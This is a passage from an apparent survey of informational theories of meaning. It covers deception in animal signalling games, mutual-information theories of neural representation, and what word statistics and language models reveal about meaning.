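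To solve this, Withrington adds a second requirement, adapted from Neander, that whatever a signal represents must also help cause the sender to produce it. Leopards cause the call, but their hunger does not. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, also describe the call as being about leopards, not hungry leopards. One could object that a fly sets off the frog's detector by being small and moving, not by being prey. Withrington answers that, according to scientists who study frogs, these features are how a frog recognises prey, not what it recognises. This answer assumes that the scientists have identified the content correctly by other means, which is fair when testing a theory but does not explain why the content is what it is.

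### Fireflies that lie

Signalling games make some of these questions more precise, because they specify the states, the signals and what each player gains. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the *Photinus* males that approach.

Suppose that 8% of the females a male passes are *Photinus* ready to mate and 2% are hungry *Photuris*, and that only these give the flash. A flash raises the probability of a mate to 0.8 and of a predator to 0.2. Both are tenfold increases, so "mate" and "predator" each have an entry of +3.32 in the signal's vector. The signal's propositional content is "mate or predator", which is always true.

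According to Isaac, Skyrms called a *Photuris* flash misinformation because it raises the probability of a mate when there is none. But the flash also raises the probability of a predator, and there is one, so Skyrms concluded that the signal conveys a kind of half-truth.

This makes misinformation too common. Any signal that covers two states raises the probability of whichever one is absent. In a game that Shea and colleagues discuss, the sender uses one signal for two states because the receiver will then choose an act that gives the sender a payoff of 10 instead of 2. The receiver gets 8, but would have got 10 by knowing the exact state. Skyrms counted this as deception, but Shea and colleagues describe it as withholding information, since the receiver acts on something true and does fairly well. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, likewise argues that Skyrms's account classifies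 some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive.

### The nearest perfect code

Birch keeps Skyrms's idea that content is information, but he takes a signal's propositional content to be the information it would carry at the separating equilibrium nearest to the population's present behaviour. A separating equilibrium is a stable arrangement in which the sender has a different signal for each state and always uses it correctly. If the population has not reached that equilibrium, the sender may sometimes use a signal in a state that the signal would rule out there, and the signal is then false.

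Birch's example is the Philip Sidney game. An animal that is either healthy or needy can ask a relative for water, but asking does it some harm. In some versions, needy animals always ask, healthy ones sometimes ask, and the relative sometimes gives water when asked. These versions have no separating equilibrium, in which only needy animals ask, because a healthy animal gains too much from the water. But there would be one if asking did enough harm. At this nearby equilibrium the signal means "I am needy", so a healthy animal that asks in the actual game sends a false signal.

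Skyrms and Barrett object that the nearest equilibrium can be far from what the sender and receiver actually do. Their example has three equally likely states and three signals. The sender uses signal 1 for both state 1 and state 2, and mixes signals 2 and 3 in state 3. If the sender uses signal 3 slightly more often than signal 2, and the receiver treats signal 1 slightly more often as a sign of state 1 than of state 2, the nearest separating equilibrium is the one in which signal 2 stands for state 2. On Birch's account, signal 2 would then mean state 2, although the sender only ever uses it in state 3.

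Birch acknowledges another problem and leaves it unsolved. Whether an equilibrium is separating depends on the list of states. When vervets give their alarm in response to a cheetah, the alarm is false if leopards and cheetahs are separate states, but true if the list has only "large cat". Treating two states as the same whenever every act has the same payoff in both would rarely help, because in nature the payoffs nearly always differ a little.

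### Contexts of common interest

Skyrms and Barrett propose looking only at situations in which the sender and the receiver have the same interests. A *Photinus* female that is ready to mate and a passing *Photinus* male both benefit if he finds her. In these situations the flash occurs only when such a female is present, so it means that one is present. The flash keeps this meaning when a *Photuris* uses it, so it is then false. Similarly, the name "Louis Vuitton" on a handbag does not come to mean "possibly fake", even if street vendors' copies outnumber the real ones.

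They connect this with an experiment on capuchin monkeys, in which experimenters put banana pieces on platforms. Low-ranking monkeys sometimes gave predator alarms there when no predator was near, and nearby dominant monkeys fled about 40% of the time. In Skyrms and Barrett's computer model, a sender and a receiver first learn an honest alarm code, and the sender then learns to misuse it when there is food to steal. The code usually survives if the sender has a chance to lie on a quarter of the occasions, but breaks down if such chances are much more frequent. This gives Fodor's asymmetry a basis in the players' interests. Lies work only because listeners respond to honest calls, while honest calls would work at least as well if no one lied.

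The proposal is less helpful with honest mistakes. A vervet that takes a cheetah for a leopard has the same interests as its listeners, so restricting the context does not remove the error. For these cases Skyrms and Barrett borrow from Birch and use the information the signal would carry at an equilibrium close to actual behaviour. The equilibrium must be close, not merely the closest, but they do not say how close. They accept that their account assigns no meaning when no equilibrium is close enough.

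### Functional content

Shea and colleagues instead give each signal two contents. The informational content is the list of new probabilities, and the functional content lists how much each state contributes to keeping the signal in use. A signal has functional content only if a selection process is holding the system at an equilibrium and the receiver responds to this signal differently from at least one other.

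To calculate the functional content, one first finds the baseline, which is what each player would get on average if there were no signals and the receiver always performed the single act that was best for it overall. Then, for each state Sᵢ and signal M, one calculates

xᵢ = p(Sᵢ|M) × Σ p(Aⱼ|M) × (the smaller of the two players' gains over baseline)

The sum runs over the acts Aⱼ that the receiver may perform in response, and the gains are those from performing Aⱼ in state Sᵢ. If either player's average payoff in that state is not above its baseline, xᵢ is set to zero. Dividing every xᵢ by their total then makes the list add up to 1. A state counts only as far as both players benefit, because the formula uses the smaller gain.

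In one example, males signal their quality to females. Mating with a high-quality male is worth 2 to each of them. Mating with a low-quality male is worth 2 to him and 0 to her, and not mating is worth 1 to each. Sending the signal lowers the sender's payoff, and lowers it more for low-quality males. High-quality males always send it, and low-quality males send it only sometimes. At the equilibrium, each kind of male sends half of the signals, and females mate in response to half of the signals they receive.

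The informational content is therefore (0.5, 0.5), which excludes neither kind of male. Without signals, a female would do best to refuse, so the baseline is 1. When she responds to the costly signal, she gets 1.5 on average if the male is high-quality and 0.5 if he is not. Only 1.5 is above the baseline, so the functional content is (1, 0), or "high-quality male". The signal is false when a low-quality male sends it. He has deceived the female if she mates with him, but has only attempted to deceive her if she refuses.

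Skyrms and Barrett analyse the firefly signal in the same way. The sender benefits whether she is a *Photinus* ready to mate or a hungry *Photuris*, but the male benefits only in the first case. The signal's functional content therefore includes only the mate, which agrees with their own account.

But the baseline causes difficulties. Another of Shea and colleagues' games has three equally likely states but only two signals, and both players receive the same payoffs.

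| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| State 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| State 3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The players do best by using one signal for states 1 and 2, answered with act 1, and the other for state 3, answered with act 3. Without signals, their best policy is always to perform act 3, which yields 4 on average. Act 1 also yields exactly 4 in state 2, so state 2 contributes nothing to the first signal's functional content. That content is just "state 1", while the signal's informational content is "state 1 or state 2". The signal is therefore false half the time, although the players are cooperating as well as they can. If the 4 in the table were 4.1, the functional content would be (0.97, 0.03, 0), or "state 1 or state 2", and the signal would never be false. Such a small change in payoff should not decide whether a signal is ever wrong.

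Alarm calls are a more serious problem. Suppose that the animal in the clearing never makes mistakes, that climbing a tree is worth 4 whether or not there is a predator, and that feeding is worth 6 in safety and 0 with a predator present. Without calls, the best policy is always to feed, for an average of 4.5. With calls the average is 5.5, so calling is useful. But a listener who climbs because of a predator gets only 4, which is below the baseline, so the call has no functional content. The same is true of any alarm if fleeing is worth no more with a predator present than without one, because always fleeing would then be worth at least as much on average as fleeing from a predator.

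Shea and colleagues recognise a related problem with signals that lower payoffs so much that both players would do better without signalling, and suggest that a more local baseline might help. The baseline for each payoff could be what the receiver would have got in the same state without signals. The alarm call would then mean "predator", because 4 is better than 0. But in the game with three states, the second signal would lose its content, since the receiver would have performed act 3 anyway. The formula therefore needs more work, but the idea behind it, that content depends on which states make a signal worth using, does not require this particular baseline.

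### Error with probabilities alone

Dretske's later theory and those of Millikan and Neander add functions to the probabilities, which come from a history of learning or selection. Shea and colleagues add a selection process that is still at work, together with the players' interests. Birch uses interests and equilibria, as do Skyrms and Barrett. Artiga, Birch and Martínez point out in *The Meaning of Biological Signals* that this lets Skyrms and Barrett avoid assigning functions to signals. Isaac tries to use only the probabilities.

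Isaac first points out, as Stegmann does about Scarantino and Piccinini's theory, that a change in probability can be real even if the likely event does not happen. Smoke from damp, smouldering grass truly means that fire is more likely, even though there is no fire. On this view, natural meaning stays factive, but what we ordinarily call a false alarm is not an error.

Isaac's second point is that error may arise when the probabilities change over time. Suppose that in autumn so many branches fall that the animal calls half the time when there is no predator, instead of one time in ten. The probability of a predator given a call drops from 0.75 to 0.375, so a call now raises the probability of a predator by only half instead of tripling it. If the call still has its old content, the threefold increase, that content no longer matches the world. Isaac leaves a full account of such errors to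 future work.

This is a real kind of error, but it differs from the one in the horse and cow example. In autumn every call would be wrong, including those that warn of an actual hawk, while in summer even a call about a branch would be right. It is also unclear why the call should keep its old content. If content depends on the current probabilities, it changes when they do, and there is no mismatch. One could argue that the summer's probabilities still determine what the call means in autumn because listeners learned to respond to it in summer, but that would bring in history again.

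## Which of the things correlated with a state does it represent?

Some neurons in a brain region called the fusiform face area fire strongly when a person sees a face. Their firing is also correlated with patterns of light on the retina, the presence of a head, and the firing of neurons between the eye and the face area. Neuroscientists usually say these neurons represent faces. A theory that bases content on correlation has to explain why they represent faces and not one of the other things.

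Several theorists have proposed that a state represents whatever it shares the most information with. On this view, the correlation between them doesn't have to be perfect, so the state can sometimes occur when the thing it represents is absent.

### Three versions of the rule

According to Usher (2001), in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, express the theory as two conditions. A state R represents S if

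p(R|S) > p(R|S′), for every other thing S′

p(S|R) > p(S|R′), for every other state R′

The first condition compares the things that might set off R, and the second compares the states that might indicate S. Suppose one brain state responds to dogs and another responds to all mammals. Dogs set off both, but a dog is more likely to be present given the first state than the second, so only the first represents dogs. If we divide both sides of the first condition by p(R) and both sides of the second by p(S), then take logarithms, both conditions become comparisons of the quantity that Scarantino took from Fano.

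Under Usher's rule, a state can represent something even if most of its occurrences are mistaken. In winter, when predators are rare, only about a third of the alarm calls in the clearing are true. But the animal is still much more likely to call when there is a predator than when there isn't, so by the first condition the call represents a predator.

Under the rule, what a state represents also depends on how it responds now, not on its history. Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, describes monkeys that learned to sort pictures of cats and dogs and then had to sort animals by a different feature, such as leg length. Some neurons that had responded to cats came to respond to long legs, and on Usher's view they then represented long legs. Swampman's states can also have content, because Swampman can sort things as well as Davidson could.

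The second condition causes trouble when two states represent the same thing. In Artiga and Sebastián's example, one network in the visual cortex and another in the auditory cortex both track the path of a moving object. If the path is slightly more probable given the visual state than given the auditory state, the condition implies that the auditory state does not represent it at all.

Chris Eliasmith, a philosopher and theoretical neuroscientist, independently developed a similar theory. In *How Neurons Mean* (2000), he proposes that a state refers to the set of causes on which it has the highest statistical dependence under all stimulus conditions, as measured by mutual information. He requires a cause to exchange energy with the state because correlation alone would give odd results. If two people look at the same cat, for example, their brain states may correlate better with each other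 than with the cat.

*A New Perspective on Representational Problems* (Eliasmith, 2005) allows for error by distinguishing what a state represents in general from what it refers to on a particular occasion. The example is a blowfly neuron that responds to horizontal motion. Across all conditions, its firing depends most on horizontal velocity. But a rapid series of stationary flashes can also make it fire. Its firing then depends most on the flashes, so it refers to them but wrongly represents them as something moving.

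Johannes Heemskerk calls his version "maxMI", for maximal mutual information. Heemskerk (2024), in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, starts with a list of candidates, E₁ to Eₙ, each of which shares some information with a state R. The content of R is the candidate Eₓ for which

I(Eₓ;R) > I(Eᵢ;R), for every other Eᵢ on the list

In Heemskerk's simplified example, a single neuron recognises faces and is active 10% of the time. It might represent the distance between the eyes, the distance between the ears or the width of the mouth, each of which has six possible values. Heemskerk invented all the figures.

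| Feature | Probabilities of its six values | Probability of firing at the first value | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye separation | 0.22, 0.14, 0.19, 0.15, 0.06, 0.24 | 0.545 | 1.147 |
| Ear separation | 0.14, 0.09, 0.26, 0.13, 0.08, 0.30 | 0.357 | 0.230 |
| Mouth width | 0.03, 0.05, 0.27, 0.31, 0.20, 0.14 | 0.667 | 0.451 |

Eye separation has the highest mutual information, so according to maxMI it is what the neuron represents.

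The figure of 1.147 bits is impossible, because mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, and a neuron that is active 10% of the time has an entropy of only 0.469 bits. The 0.545 is also too high, because the first eye separation alone would then make the neuron fire 12% of the time (0.22 × 0.545). We can repair the example by lowering 0.545 to 0.4 and assuming that, for each feature, the neuron is equally likely to fire at all the other values. The three amounts are then 0.166, 0.062 and 0.043 bits, and eye separation still has the largest.

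The example also shows that maxMI selects a variable, in this case eye separation. A variable is neither true nor false, so we can't say that the neuron has made a mistake unless we also know which separation its firing stands for.

### Why nearer causes win

A face affects the neuron by way of the retina. If it has no other route, the data-processing inequality applies. In the chain of second-hand alarms, this meant that a later signal could not carry more information about the predator than an earlier one did. Because mutual information is symmetric, we can also start from the other end of the chain:

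I(face; neuron) ≤ I(retinal pattern; neuron)

Suppose that half the pictures in an experiment show a face. A face-like pattern appears on the retina with probability 0.9 if there is a face and 0.1 if there is none, and a neuron fires with probability 0.9 if the pattern is there and 0.1 if it is not. The neuron's firing then carries 0.531 bits of information about the pattern but only 0.320 bits about the face. The second figure is lower because the neuron sometimes responds to things that merely look like faces and misses faces in poor light.

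The rule therefore seems to imply that the neuron represents the retinal pattern. But signals from the retina pass through other neurons before reaching it, so by the same argument it would seem to represent the last of these instead.

Usher's first condition has the same result. In this example, the neuron fires with probability 0.82 given a face and 0.9 given the pattern. The probability given a face is an average over all the patterns a face can produce, so the probability given at least one of those patterns must be as high or higher.

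Artiga and Sebastián call this the "wrong distality attribution problem". It is hard to solve together with the disjunction problem, in which a state's content expands to cover everything that causes it. In *Disjunction and distality*, Roche and Sober (2019) examined 8 basic theories that use only causes and probabilities, and 240 combinations of them. Some could solve one problem and some the other, but none could solve both.

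### Restricting the candidates

All three theorists avoid this result by limiting what the rule may choose from. Usher compares an object only with other kinds that the network knows. An animal that can sort cats from dogs need not be able to sort patterns on its own retina, so those patterns are not candidates. This restriction comes from the animal's abilities, not from information theory. It also seems to assume some of what the theory should explain, because we can't say that an animal knows the kind "cat", and not just a range of cat-like appearances, unless we already know what its states represent.

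Eliasmith recognised that the simple rule would lead to a kind of solipsism, with neurons mostly representing other neurons. Eliasmith's final version, in *Neurosemantics and Categories*, excludes anything in the theory's description of the brain's own computations. When someone reaches for a pen, for example, one circuit predicts the signals that will come back from the arm. Its activity correlates best with those signals, but they are part of the computation, so the circuit represents the position of the arm instead.

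Artiga and Sebastián object that many people think computations are defined over representations, in which case we would have to know which states are representations before applying the restriction. They also point out that some brain states do represent other brain states. Eliasmith had allowed for one such case, in which a person watches a live scan of their own brain and thinks about what it shows. In that case, the screen links the thought to the brain state, so the link doesn't run through the brain's internal computations.

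The restriction does not exclude light, because light is outside the brain. Eliasmith gives several reasons why a state that represents a dog does not represent the photons coming from it. One is that no particular photon matters to the state, which continues after any given photon is gone. This is correct, but the data-processing inequality applies to the whole pattern of light, not to single photons. Eliasmith also notes that people can hear, smell and touch dogs. If information arrives through several senses, not all of it has to pass through the light, and the dog may share more information with the state than the light does. But all of it still has to pass through the combined input to the senses. Eliasmith answers that the dog is a much simpler referent than this set of inputs, and that people ascribe properties to the referent, such as viciousness, that photons cannot have. These are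 reasonable grounds for choosing the dog, but they concern simplicity and the use of the state, not the amount of information.

Heemskerk openly relies on functions. The candidates must be able to help explain a capacity of the system, such as recognising faces. Heemskerk takes this idea of function from the philosopher Robert Cummins, for whom a part's function is what it contributes to a capacity of the whole. A function in this sense does not depend on evolutionary history, unlike the functions in most versions of teleosemantics. Heemskerk also requires that the senses can detect any differences between the candidates, and that later stages of processing can use the differences between the neuron's states.

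Retinal patterns also contribute to recognising faces, so this kind of function does not exclude them on its own. Heemskerk excludes them by studying capacities directed at things outside the body. Once we describe the capacity as recognising faces rather than responding to retinal patterns, mutual information can help decide which features of a face the neuron represents, but it does not determine how far along the causal chain to look.

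Even if functions have to do this, information still plays an important role, at least in maxMI, though Artiga and Sebastián suspect it may not. Eye separation and mouth width are equally far along the chain and could both help with recognising faces, so the function rules out neither, and the choice between them depends on the amounts of information.

### Dividing up the world

Even if we consider only things at the right distance, we can divide the world into states in different ways. Birch called this the partition problem. Suppose that all the false alarms in the clearing are reactions to falling branches, and that the animal always calls when a branch falls and there is no predator. We can then describe the situation with two states or with three.

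| States on the list | Probability of a call in each state | What the call represents by Usher's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Predator; no predator | 0.9; 0.1 | Predator |
| Predator; falling branch without a predator; neither | 0.9; 1; 0 | Falling branch without a predator |

The animal and the clearing are the same under both lists. The first list combines falling branches with the many quiet moments when the animal does not call, which hides how reliably falling branches set off the alarm. The probability of a call in a broad state is an average of its probabilities in the narrower states within it. Dividing the broad state therefore produces at least one candidate that does as well or better, such as "large hawk in good light" instead of "predator".

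Artiga and Sebastián describe a similar case in nature. The dronefly looks like a honeybee, and predators avoid both. If droneflies set off a predator's brain state more reliably than bees do, Usher's rule implies that the state represents droneflies. That would leave unexplained why the predator avoids them, since droneflies are harmless food. Listing both insects together as "bee-like insect" would remove the competition between them, but the state would then be correct every time a dronefly set it off.

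The rule for average mutual information also favours detail. A coarse description can be worked out from a more detailed one, so by the data-processing inequality it cannot share more information with the neuron than the detailed one does. Likewise, if Heemskerk's list included "eye separation, ear separation and mouth width taken together", none of those features alone could share more information with the neuron than the combination. Limiting the candidates to differences that the senses can detect limits the detail but does not exclude the combination.

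Artiga's *Models, Information and Meaning* divides the partition problem into two, using models of vervet monkeys' alarm calls. The "quantity problem" is how many states a model should have. It could have "predator" and "no predator", or one state for each kind of predator, or separate states for near and distant snakes. The "assignment problem" is what the states stand for. Three states could stand for eagles, leopards and snakes, or for a screech, a growl and a hiss, and the probabilities might be the same in either case.

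Artiga argues that any solution faces a dilemma. If the choice of states depends on what is useful to the modeller, so does the meaning of the call. But the monkeys' calls presumably had meanings before anyone modelled them. If the choice depends instead on which states the calls are about, the model presupposes a theory of meaning and so cannot provide one.

This dilemma is less serious for a theory that gets its list from a function or from the interests of the sender and receiver, because these do not depend on who makes the model. For example, vervets respond differently to eagles and leopards, which is a reason to treat them as separate states. But such a theory is no longer based on information alone.

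### What neuroscientists do

Heemskerk claims that some neuroscientists already use maxMI without stating it, and cites several of their methods as evidence. One is the spike-triggered average, in which researchers show an animal many random images and average those that came just before a neuron fired. This can reveal the feature that the neuron responds to. Another method searches for the "maximally informative dimensions" of the stimulus, meaning the features that share the most information with the neuron's firing. Researchers also use conditional mutual information, which measures how much information two variables share when a third is already known.

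The search for maximally informative dimensions supports Heemskerk best, because it ranks features by mutual information. A spike-triggered average can miss an informative feature. If a neuron responds equally to a bright bar on a dark background and a dark bar on a bright one, the two kinds of image cancel out and the average is plain grey, even though the neuron's firing provides information about whether there is a bar. All these methods start from stimuli and features that researchers have chosen, so they show how neuroscientists choose among candidates, but not that information determines which candidates to consider.

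The philosopher Frances Egan denies that content explains anything in such research. As Heemskerk (2025) describes her argument, the mathematical function a neural structure computes is enough to explain the capacity. For example, one brain circuit tracks where the eyes are pointing by adding up commands for eye velocity over time. On Egan's view, we explain how the circuit works by saying that it computes this sum and how it does so. Saying that its activity represents eye position is a "gloss" that connects the mathematics with what readers want to know about. Researchers choose the gloss for convenience from among the many things correlated with the activity, so there is no hidden rule for philosophers to discover.

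Heemskerk accepts Egan's standards for what would make content explanatory but argues that some studies meet them. These studies describe the content in measurable terms, such as the positions of landmarks on a face, and examine what later stages of processing can decode from a neuron's activity. A change in content then changes what the system does. Measuring a correlation does not show whether the brain uses the information that experimenters find.

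The disagreement depends partly on what needs explaining. The same calculation could take place in an animal that had never seen a face, so the calculation alone does not explain how a monkey recognises a face. We also have to mention how the inputs are related to faces, much as Mann has to mention the customer's letter to explain a decoder's success. Egan could accept this and still deny that calling the relation "representation" adds anything to the explanation. Heemskerk concedes that content may be only a gloss in much of cognitive science, and claims a hidden rule only for the areas of neuroscience that use these more exact methods.

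## How much meaning can be learned from the statistics of words?

Words correlate with things in the world and with one another. In English text, "snow" often appears near "winter" and seldom near "algebra". Anyone can count such patterns without knowing what the words mean. Shannon's work on English relied on them, and so does the first stage of training a language model, a computer program that predicts text.

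### Shannon's experiments on English

In his 1948 paper, Shannon produced random texts that copied more and more of the statistics of English. For one of them, he opened a book at random and wrote down a letter, turned to another page, read on until he met that letter again, and wrote down the letter after it. He repeated this with each new letter, turning to another page each time. The same method works with words.

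| What the text copies | How it begins | Entropy (bits per character) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the alphabet and the space | XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ | 4.8 |
| How common each letter is | OCRO HLI RGWR NMIELWIS | 4.0 |
| How often each letter follows another | ON IE ANTSOUTINYS ARE | 3.3 |
| How often each letter follows two others | IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT | 3.1 |
| How common each word is | REPRESENTING AND SPEEDILY IS AN GOOD | 2.1 |
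| How often each word follows another | THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN | no figure |

Later in the last text, ten consecutive words that mention an attack on an English writer could come from a real sentence, but they do not report an attack on anyone.

The entropies come from Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He had no frequency tables for longer sequences of letters, so he relied on people, who implicitly know a great deal about the statistics of their language. He asked them to guess an unfamiliar text one character at a time. In one passage, the guesser got 89 of 129 characters right at the first attempt, and most of the mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables. In another passage, the guesser kept trying until each character was right. Of 102 characters, 79 took one guess, 8 took two, and 8 took more than five.

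Shannon pointed out that the list of how many guesses each character took contains all the information in the text. An identical twin who always made the same guesses as the guesser could recover the text from the list. Most of the numbers on the list are ones, so its entropy is low, and the entropy of the text cannot be higher. When the guesser knew the previous 100 characters, the first guess was right 80% of the time. Shannon calculated that the entropy was then between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character.

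The guessers probably used meaning, although these figures do not measure it. Someone who reads "The pond froze because it was so c" can guess "cold" from knowing about ice. Teahan and Cleary (1996), whose program compressed English to 1.46 bits per character, doubted that programs working only with characters could improve dramatically. They wrote that people have semantic information that the computer models of the time had "no hope of accessing". Later language models have predicted text far better than theirs. Either those models have acquired some of this information from text, or good prediction needs less of it than Teahan and Cleary thought.

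### Measuring a word by its neighbours

The computer scientist John Bullinaria and the psychologist Joseph Levy tested how much information about meaning simple counts contain. For their first study, Bullinaria and Levy (2007), in *Extracting Semantic Representations from Word Co-occurrence Statistics*, used the British National Corpus, a collection of about 90 million words of English. They counted how often each word c appeared close to each target word t, and calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the pair:

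PMI(c, t) = log ( p(c|t) / p(c) )

This is the formula for an entry in Skyrms's vector, with neighbouring words in place of states of the world. Suppose "snow" makes up one in 10,000 of all words but one in 500 of the words next to "winter". The ratio is 20, and its base-2 logarithm, 4.3, is the entry for "snow" in the vector for "winter". Words with similar meanings tend to have similar neighbours, so their vectors should be similar too.

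One of the tests consisted of 80 questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language. For example, one task was to choose which of "appropriately", "uniquely", "tremendously" and "decidedly" is closest in meaning to "enormously". The program chose the word whose vector was closest to that of the given word. Its best score was 85.0%. Applicants to American universities from non-English-speaking countries averaged 64.5%, and guessing would give 25%.

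In a second paper, Bullinaria and Levy (2012) used two billion words from British websites and reduced the weight of the patterns that varied most from word to word. The strongest of these patterns mainly concerned people's names. The scores rose to between 97.5% and 100%. They warned that the perfect score could be luck, because they had tried many settings on a short test.

### The problem of negative values

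Isaac treats the 2007 study as a test of his theory that a signal's content is its vector of changes in probability. But on the synonym test, the unmodified PMI vectors did worst of all the kinds Bullinaria and Levy tried. The best were PMI vectors with every negative value set to zero.

Isaac blames the size of the corpus. If two words never appear together, their PMI is minus infinity, and in a small corpus this can happen by chance. Suppose that two unrelated words each make up one in 100,000 of the words in a corpus of 90 million. Each occurs about 900 times and so has 1,800 immediate neighbours, which would include the other word only 0.018 times on average. The correct PMI is zero, but the calculated value will almost certainly be minus infinity. Even in a corpus of two billion words, the expected number is only 0.4. Isaac adds that the modified vectors had an even larger advantage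 when Bullinaria and Levy used a smaller corpus.

This explains many of the extreme values but not all of them. Grammar makes some combinations rare in any amount of text. As Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, point out, verbs hardly ever come straight after words like "the". (This is Omer Levy, not Joseph.)

In a later experiment, Salle and Villavicencio (*Why So Down?*, 2019) trained word vectors on 3.8 billion words of Wikipedia and raised every PMI value below −2 to −2. They tested the vectors on analogies of meaning (Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to Norway), analogies of grammar ("walking" is to "walked" as "swimming" is to "swam") and on identifying parts of speech.

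| Values used in training | Meaning analogies | Grammar analogies | Parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative values only | 3.6% | 7.1% | 89.6% |
| All, with negative values set to zero | 80.3% | 62.2% | 92.5% |
| All, with negative values down to −2 | 80.3% | 65.1% | 92.6% |
| None (random vectors) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 55.2% |

Keeping the negative values made no difference to the meaning analogies, and on their own these values were useful mainly for grammar. The 2007 results fit this pattern. With both of the distance measures that Bullinaria and Levy tried on the two versions, setting negative values to zero improved the scores on all three tests of meaning but lowered them on sorting words by part of speech. (They reported no result for unmodified vectors with cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors and suited the modified ones best, so some of the gap between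 best and worst may be due to the distance measure.)

A shortage of data therefore explains why negative values did harm, but not why discarding them does so little damage. If a word's content were its whole vector, discarding the negative values should lose part of that content. The entries of minus infinity even determine a signal's propositional content on Skyrms's account. Levy and Goldberg suggest that people judge similarity by positive associations. For example, people more readily associate Canada with snow than with the absence of deserts.

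Isaac also uses the 2007 study against the view that content consists of the new probabilities. Vectors of these probabilities did worse than the modified PMI vectors with every distance measure Bullinaria and Levy used. This is a good reason to compare words using PMI, since dividing by p(c) stops very common neighbours such as "the" from dominating the comparison. The result supports less strongly the claim that PMI is a word's content, because anyone who knows how common the words are can convert between the probabilities and the PMI values.

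### From word vectors to language models

PMI vectors are long, with an entry for every possible neighbour. In 2013 a program called word2vec popularised learning much shorter vectors, with a few hundred numbers each. Its best-known method gives every word two vectors, one for its use as a target and one for its use as a neighbour. During training, the program receives real pairs of neighbouring words mixed with k times as many random pairs. For each pair, it calculates the product of the target's vector and the neighbour's vector by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. It adjusts the vectors so that this product predicts whether the pair is real.

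Levy and Goldberg worked out what this product should be. A real pair consists of t and c with probability p(t,c), and a random pair does so with probability p(t)p(c). The odds that the pair is real are therefore p(t,c) / (k p(t)p(c)), and the best product is the logarithm of these odds:

product = PMI(c, t) − log k

Short vectors cannot reproduce every PMI value exactly, so the method approximates them and gives priority to common words. Levy and Goldberg thus showed that a program with no explicit PMI calculation was learning almost the same statistics that Bullinaria and Levy had counted.

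Language models use much more context than a word's immediate neighbours. Given a stretch of text, they assign a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the model to reduce its cross-entropy:

cross-entropy = Σ p(x) log₂ (1 / q(x))

Here p(x) is how often token x comes next in real text, and q(x) is the probability the model gives it. Suppose a phrase continues with "snow" three quarters of the time and with "rain" otherwise. The entropy of the next word is 0.811 bits. A model that gives each word a probability of one half has a cross-entropy of 1 bit, and the extra 0.189 bits are the relative entropy between the real probabilities and the model's. Cross-entropy is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. It is also the negative of the expected logarithmic score, so this training rewards a model for accuracy in the same way as that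 score rewards a listener, except that the model has to predict text.

Recent definitions of semantic information also use predictions of text. *Semantic Information* (Philipp, Kölbl and Richter, 2026) proposes that a word carries semantic information about a document if knowing the word reduces the document's surprisal for a language processor. Tests on English fairy tales and German news supported related predictions. By this definition, "wolf" can carry a lot of information about a fairy tale whether or not wolves exist.

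Bai (2025), in *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN*, hopes to extend Shannon's theory to Weaver's upper levels by replacing the bit with the token, which he calls the carrier of meaning. But changing the unit cannot supply the meaning. If we extended the example of the reversed alarm code to a whole language, replacing every token in the training text one for one with an arbitrary number, the model could still reach the same cross-entropy.

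Predicting text is now only the first stage of training. Developers then train models on examples of good answers, on people's preferences between answers, and on programming and mathematics tasks where a computer can check the result. Many models also learn from images, and many can use tools such as search engines. In late 2026, models can often complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

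### The octopus and the bear

Critics objected to word statistics as a theory of meaning long before current language models existed. Bullinaria and Levy describe an experiment from 2000 in which Arthur Glenberg and David Robertson asked whether a sweater full of leaves or one full of water would make a better substitute for a pillow. People know the answer at once, but a system based on word counts could not distinguish the two. Curt Burgess, who had helped develop a similar system, replied that the test was unfair because the system had not learned from relevant text. Current language models answer such questions easily, which supports Burgess. But Glenberg and Robertson also objected that symbols defined only by other symbols are never connected to the world, and correct answers do not settle that objection.

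Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, turned this objection into a general argument. They define meaning as the relation between linguistic form and communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to get across. Intents usually concern something outside language. A system trained only to predict strings is given only the forms, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn how they relate to intents.

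To illustrate this, they imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages by an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one islander in the other's place. Small talk goes well. But when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to say, because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks.

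This prediction about behaviour has not held up for models trained on far more text than two islanders could send. Such models give sensible advice about bears. But Bender and Koller's main argument does not depend on it. They could say that the advice makes sense because people who had dealt with bears wrote the original texts, and because the islander understands the reply.

### Do relations among words fix their meaning?

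Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in *Meaning Without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022) that much of a word's meaning lies in its role among other concepts. This is plausible for "uncle", "because" and "prime number". Someone who knows that an uncle is a parent's brother, and can draw the right conclusions from this, understands a lot about the word even if they have never met an uncle. The reply is strongest for mathematics, where a term's relations to other terms may be all there is to understand, and where language models have been very successful.

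There is evidence that models use such relations internally. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how a model answered when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A pattern of activity associated with Texas appeared before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced this pattern with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model was not just repeating a word that often occurs near "Dallas".

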